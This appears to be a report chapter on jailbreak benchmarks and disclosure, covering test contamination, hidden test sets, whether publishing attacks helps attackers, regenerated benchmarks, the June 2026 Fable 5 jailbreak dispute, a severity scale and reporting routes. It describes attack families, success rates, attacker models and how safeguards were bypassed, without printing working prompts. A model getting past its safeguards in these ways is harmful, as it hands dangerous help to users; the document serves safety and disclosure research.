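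Finally, a public test loses value once developers train on it, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of new attacks, and its developer has taught it to refuse 400 of the 500 attacks in a public test. If it still fails on 20% of the other 100, it will fail on 20 of the 500, and its measured failure rate will be 4%. Contamination can happen by accident, since companies collect training text from the internet, where researchers publish their tests.

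### Hidden test sets

MLCommons tries to prevent contamination by keeping its official test prompts secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 hidden prompts for official grades. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 types of harm. A tenth of the practice set is public, to show what the test is like, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons also has reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting.

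Both sets are random draws from the same pool, which allows a simple check. A model that has trained on neither should fail about equally often on each. If its true failure rate is 1%, the difference between the two measured rates should stay within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 12,000) ≈ 0.25 percentage points

about 95% of the time, assuming the prompts are independent. A model that did better on the practice set by much more than this has probably trained on it.

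A small difference is less informative. The companies that wrote the prompts could produce some as variants of a common original, and the random draw may have put variants of the same original in both sets. Training on the practice prompts could then improve a model's score on the hidden ones without making it safer against anything else.

MLCommons keeps its judge secret too. A developer with a copy could use it to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score even if the model weren't perfectly safe. The rules also forbid tuning a model to refuse whole topics that the test covers, and a company that breaks the rules can be permanently banned.

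Keeping the prompts secret has limits and drawbacks. Unless the testers run the model themselves, they have to send the hidden prompts to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to save them. Outsiders can't read the prompts, so they have to trust MLCommons to ensure their quality. The hidden set is also a fixed list, and it represents users who know only basic tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted their attacks to a particular model would succeed much more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps of optimisation.

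Another option is to hide the scenarios and have attackers write new attacks for them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition in March and April 2026 where participants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, all running on the same open model. Participants could use ten scenarios for development, and the organisers used 21 others for scoring. Defenders had no list of attacks to memorise, though the success rates depended on who took part. The paper now describes the 21 scoring scenarios in detail, so another blind test would need new ones.

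### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these arguments. It responds to a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because the company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

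Shevlane and Dafoe argue that openness works there because of particular facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws without help. These facts may not hold in other fields, so the paper sets out what to ask before publishing. Three questions matter most for attack datasets:

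- Would attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- Are they able to use it?
- Can defenders fix the problem, and get the fix to everyone who needs it?

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered it. The paper calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". As a rough model, the effect on one person is

gain = chance of being able to use the material × chance of not having it otherwise

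The table uses invented numbers to show how the form of a release changes who benefits.

| | Novice | Hobbyist | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would find similar attacks alone | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Can use ready-made prompts | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gain from ready-made prompts | 86% | 60% | 5% |
| Can use a description of the strategies | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Gain from a description | 10% | 42% | 5% |

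Publishing only a description of an attack mainly withholds help from novices. That protection has probably weakened since 2020, because language models can now turn a description into an attack. If this raised a novice's chance of using a description from 10% to 60%, the gain would rise to 57%.

Defenders, too, differ in what they already know. A company with a large red team may know about a weakness that a small developer learns of only from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. They suggest asking what policy the whole field should follow, because nobody would hold anything back if every researcher reasoned like that.

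"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise each other.

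This reason applies less to jailbreaks, because the fault is in a model that its developer can retrain or surround with filters. A jailbreak of a hosted product is fairly similar to a software flaw, except that a fix may block one kind of attack and leave the underlying weakness in place. A jailbreak of a downloadable model is more like the paper's example of a researcher who, in 2003, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

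Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Shevlane and Dafoe measure how often people misuse released material. The GPT-4chan case doesn't help much because its training data came from a forum, not a red team. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from more than 2 million real conversations, including some from jailbreaking communities. Jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, and their complexity stayed stable over time while the models' answers became less toxic.

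Creo and colleagues warn that academics could upset this balance by publishing attacks more sophisticated than those people currently use. Their results could also mean that most users ignore published research. Measuring the complexity of prompts can't show whether users draw on that research, because a copied prompt may be as simple as one the user wrote. People who intend serious harm may also be too rare to affect averages over millions of conversations.

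### Old prompts, working attacks and trained attackers

Old prompts are usually safe to publish once the main developers have blocked them, since attackers can already find most of them online. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) measured how well some older public prompts still worked on ten models. Plain requests from the HarmBench set succeeded 18.4% of the time. Adding "Do Anything Now" templates, which users had shared for years, raised the rate only to 27.4%. But a prompt that one company has blocked may still work on other models, as the DeepSeek case shows, so it makes sense to test old prompts on widely used downloadable models before publishing the prompts.

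A varied set of attacks that still work is much more dangerous. Attackers could find some of them alone, but few could match an effort as large as the agent competition. Anyone who can copy and paste can use the attacks, and a varied set is more likely than a narrow one to contain something that works on a new model. Defenders would have to block every family in the set. The people who collected the attacks have good reason to give them to the affected developers first.

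WildJailbreak may belong in this group. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its prompts succeeded 63.2% of the time in the year after its release. Its underlying requests differ from HarmBench's, though, and may be milder. How much the disguises contributed to the success rate is unclear without a test of the same requests in plain form. The release has also given small developers safety data they could not have produced themselves, so the high success rate doesn't prove that publishing was a mistake.

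Whether to release a trained attacker model depends heavily on how capable it is. Tava's paper names the starting model, the training settings and the public benchmarks, and each job ran on a single GPU, so a skilled outsider could probably train something similar. A novice might not manage that, but could ask an off-the-shelf reasoning model to attack, as Hagendorff and colleagues did. Tava's attackers had also grown repetitive, which should make their output easier to block. Releasing them would probably have added little danger, and it would have let other researchers study directly how the attacks became repetitive.

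It is reasonable for OpenAI to keep GPT-Red private, although outsiders then have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well it performs. Training it took so much computing power that very few outsiders could train a similar model. Defenders can't patch against its attacks in advance, because it can write new ones for each target. Anyone with the weights could also train it further against a patched model, which worked well for the small attackers in Diao and colleagues' experiments.

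### Options between full release and secrecy

| Approach | Can others check the results? | Can other developers train on the attacks? | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on request | Only approved people | Only approved developers | Nothing, unless someone leaks the data |
| Delayed release | Yes, but later | Yes, but later | Attacks that some developers have had time to block |
| Strategies and totals only | Partly | Only by writing their own examples | Ideas for attacks |
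| Hidden test set | Only through the testers | No | Very little |
| Regenerated benchmark | Yes, by rerunning the code | Yes | Code that produces working attacks |

Access on request works best with few recipients. If each of 20 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. With 100 recipients, it is 63%. But a short list probably favours large companies and well-known universities, which need the data least.

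Delaying the release of an attack dataset helps only if someone uses the time to fix the weaknesses it exposes. Companies can fix models they host. If a model's weights are downloadable, a delay can't protect the old copies, though it may give the developer time to improve the next version. A dataset also covers many weaknesses, so the slowest fix could hold up the whole release. The dataset's owners could instead publish each family of attacks once the main developers have blocked it.

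Strategies and totals alone can give readers useful evidence of narrowing. Among Tava's seven families, hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. But the families are so general that attackers learn almost nothing new from their names. Defenders learn little either, since a developer can't train a filter on percentages. Li and colleagues' list of tactics from commercial projects is more useful to both sides.

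Regenerated benchmarks address contamination by replacing the prompts regularly. Zhang and colleagues start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run several existing attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts. They then try each prompt on all four models and select 500 that work on as many of them as possible. They test every other model on the same 500 prompts, so the comparison is fair, and rerunning the process produces a new set with little human effort.

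The table compares the results with those from older public sets on ten models that weren't used to choose the prompts. Two models count as separated if the 95% intervals for their success rates don't overlap.

| Prompts | Average success rate | Pairs of models separated | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% |
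| Random selection from the new pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Most successful single messages | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Best single messages for each request | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Best mixed selection of conversations | 78.1% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

Choosing the most successful prompts for a dataset gives the highest success rate but makes models harder to tell apart, because most prompts then break most models. The dataset covers more requests if the best prompts are chosen for each request in turn, though this lowers the success rate somewhat.

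A replacement benchmark is useful only if it ranks models in much the same way as the old one. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt theirs without any of the original prompts and compared the two rankings of ten models. The rank correlation was 0.822, where 1 means identical rankings. The measure they used, Kendall's tau, depends on how many of the 45 possible pairs of models change order:

1 − 2 × (pairs that change order) / 45

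A value of 0.822 means that four pairs changed order.

New prompts can't remove contamination completely. The rebuilt benchmark used the same requests and attack methods, so a model trained on the old version would have learned to resist the same families of attack, and its score could still be too good. Adding new attack methods at each update would help, and the researchers found that more methods also made the benchmark more effective.

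Zhang and colleagues argue that releasing their code poses no significant risk because the attack methods it uses are already public. Those methods are public, but the selection step added to them raised the average success rate from 53.1% to 81.8%, and an attacker could run it as easily as a tester could. Keeping each new set of prompts private would give little protection if the code were public, since anyone could generate a similar set.

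Regeneration also doesn't replace human testers. In the study, only 7% of the benchmark's attacks worked on a version of Llama 3 8B with the representation rerouting defence. When Li and colleagues had human testers attack the same defence in conversations, the testers succeeded on 52% of the requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts attacks and the other counts requests, but a developer who saw only the 7% would probably think the model was much safer than it was.

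## Reporting and rating a newly found jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak that still works has to decide whom to tell and whether to publish it, and the developer has to judge how urgent a fix is. Software companies settled most of these questions decades ago, but AI companies are only starting to. In June 2026, a leading model went offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was.

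### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5 for defensive work. It made Fable 5 generally available with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

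Outsiders in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, had already spent more than 1,000 hours testing these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. But the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model as the source of this account. Anthropic therefore knew at launch that experts could get past at least some of the safeguards, and it said at the time that probably no model could be made fully robust.

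Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached US officials within days of the launch. According to CNAS, officials heard that several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department intervened when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

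On 12 June the department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The US government had never used this power to restrict an AI model before.

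The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and adaptive attackers have broken many defences that worked well against a known attack.

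### How serious the finding was

The administration treated the report as credible and urgent. CNAS quotes officials describing the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". In its first statement, Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that only verbal evidence supported it. Officials still had reason to be cautious, because if the bypass had opened up the model's full abilities, anyone with an account could have used skills that Anthropic had meant for a few trusted partners.

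After reviewing the report, Anthropic argued that the technique had given the researchers nothing new. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

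This is good evidence that the results in the Amazon report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about how far the technique could have gone. To find that out, a tester would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find, but the comparison Anthropic describes covers the ones already in the report. Anthropic also doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models, and a model finds a flaw more easily if the prompt points it to the right code.

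The exploit is harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the behaviour that the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. But a few days later, it published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which classed exploit development as high-risk and said that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the safeguards failed to block something they were meant to block, even if the failure gave attackers little help.

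A narrow bypass like this one was to be expected. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only gets a request through the margin is likely to turn up whether or not the protection around the most dangerous tasks is sound, so finding one is only slight evidence of a serious weakness. It does show that the classifiers sometimes fail, but Anthropic had not claimed that they always work.

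### Anthropic's severity scale

There was no agreed way to settle disputes over how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the scale's publication on 3 July. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

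The level depends on four scores. CNAS had proposed its own four a week earlier, and three of them are similar.

| Anthropic's axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No further | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Unlocks |
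| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs once they know the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | None |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or as good as public | Diffusion |

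CNAS's remaining axis is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth.

Anthropic adds the four scores together:

initial score = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

and converts the sum to a level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational, whatever its other scores would have been.

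Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to spot one type of flaw in web software somewhat faster than existing tools can. She gives it 2 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization. She tells only the developer, so discoverability is 0 and the sum is 5. A week later somebody posts the prompt online. If discoverability is scored out of 4, as capability gain is, it rises to 4 and the sum rises to 9. The model is no more capable, but far more people can now misuse it. A developer that had planned to include the fix in its next update might now have to release the fix at once.

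Adding scores for such different things makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If each point doubled the risk, the four points for publication would multiply it by 16. A capability gain of zero therefore needs its own rule. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless even when thousands of people have it, but simple addition would still raise its score as it spread.

By Anthropic's account, the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report would score at or near zero for capability gain, because weaker models could find them. Officials might have scored the report higher on 12 June, before anyone had published a comparison with other models. A shared scale wouldn't have removed that disagreement, but both sides would have known which test they needed to run.

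The capability score also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. A company's ratings therefore depend partly on its competitors. If another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, an existing jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do, and its score falls.

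Discoverability is hard to score before a technique becomes public. Under the draft, a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted finder keeps secret gets zero. A simple trick that one honest person has reported fits both descriptions. Scoring it zero would be too optimistic, because different people often find the same attack, as happened with GPT-Red's new type of prompt injection.

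Anthropic can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. It might raise the level, for instance, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. This rule only partly protects against a developer that wants to play down a finding, because the developer still chooses the four scores.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcomed the draft in August and asked other developers to join and to extend the work beyond cybersecurity. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic,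 Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum, so its proposal may have grown out of the July draft.

CVSS has inspired at least one other scheme, 0din.ai's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which ranks jailbreak tactics across models and topics. Having several scales is a problem if the same finding is rated high on one and medium on another. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the partners behind Anthropic's draft also want a standard definition of "universal jailbreak".

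### A jailbreak announced in public

Soon after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed the model's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the evidence consisted of screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it). Pliny credited a method that used several AI agents to write the prompts.

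Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly every language model, but hadn't bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

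This dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. CNAS describes a jailbreak as extra text that tricks a system into answering a forbidden request, and Pliny's method may well have done that. Anthropic counted only a bypass that gave real help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack or a biological weapon. Under the CJS scale, the two sides could agree that Pliny had bypassed some refusals and then argue about the capability gain, which they could test. The system prompt would not count, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

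Headlines leave out such distinctions. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks, but didn't say whether he meant Pliny's method, Amazon's or another. A reader could easily have concluded that Fable 5 would now help anyone launch a cyberattack on a bank.

### Where a finder can report

Many jailbreakers post their findings on X, partly because they lack good alternatives. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave surveyed the official routes for reporting jailbreaks and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete one. Barton-Cooper has tried to report a jailbreak himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

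| Route | Who can use it | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other affected companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with the company's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes |
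| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No agreement to sign | No agreement to sign |

Anthropic launched the cyber programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne when it brought Fable 5 back. The programme doesn't pay finders, but it is much more open than the company's CBRN bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects the pressure on Anthropic after the export controls rather than the severity of the risks. Secrecy is also easier to justify in biology, because a company can patch a software flaw before attackers exploit it, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret for a long time, but not stopping a finder from ever mentioning that a jailbreak existed, even after the company has fixed it.

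Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers users to report bad answers inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found buttons for complaining about a particular answer but nowhere to describe a method. They also dispute that fixes have to be slow, and Peng and colleagues' experiments with rapid response support them, at least for new versions of an attack the developer has already seen.

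SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

### Attacks that work on several companies' models

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is more dangerous and harder to report. The same technique can be more severe on one model than another, because capability gain depends on what the model can do. A company with a weak model might reasonably rate the jailbreak as informational and let the finder publish it. But publication would raise the discoverability score for every other company, including one whose model could give expert help with a cyberattack. The companies therefore need to agree on when to publish, and the most severe rating should decide the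 date.

Security researchers have long handled software flaws in this way. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has accepted reports, told the affected companies, helped to arrange fixes and published advisories afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do the same for AI. A report would go through roughly these steps:

1. The finder sends the method and the evidence to the clearing house, which checks who the finder is.
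2. Specialists confirm that the answers are really dangerous and rate them on a standard scale.
3. The clearing house tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.
4. The developers fix their models during a limited embargo and share what worked.
5. The finder then describes the work publicly, with credit and a payment from a fund that the developers finance.

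In June 2026, such a process would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department the same written evidence on the same day.

The proposal does not fix the length of the embargo. The older custom for software was a few months, during which finders could privately tell other affected parties. Anthropic put a new classifier in place within 18 days of the directive, but both models were offline and the government was waiting. Longer embargoes give slower companies time to catch up, but also give others time to find the same jailbreak. If an attacker has a 10% chance each month of finding it independently, the chance that it has been found is 27% after three months (1 − 0.9^3) and 47% after six. A jailbreak made from well-known techniques probably needs a shorter embargo than one that took a specialist team months to develop.

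Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, according to its *Publications*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, since outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others.

CNAS would give much of the clearing house's work to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise any public disclosure. A government body could make a slow company act, and it may have classified knowledge of what attackers can already do. But people who find jailbreaks might hesitate to report them to an agency that can also take a model offline, and foreign researchers and companies might not trust it at all. An independent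 body would be easier to trust, but developers could ignore it.

### What protects the finder

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Security researchers often have a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer safe harbour. Someone who honestly reports a jailbreak could then risk losing their account, or worse.

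A non-disclosure agreement gives the finder a recognised place to report but can silence them indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit such agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert. At present, a company that has advertised its model as resistant to jailbreaks also decides whether someone has jailbroken it.

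Companies have reasons to avoid hearing about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. Ignoring an emailed report leaves less of a record than grading it. A rule that treated ignoring a credible report as negligence would reverse that incentive, though companies would need some protection against large numbers of worthless reports.

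Treating people who find jailbreaks poorly can also make everyone less safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's earlier warning that someone without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it to criminals. Others may publish it out of frustration or to force a quick fix.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to the CERT Coordination Center. Someone who finds a jailbreak that affects several companies can use it to report the problem in one place, but this will only help if those companies respond.
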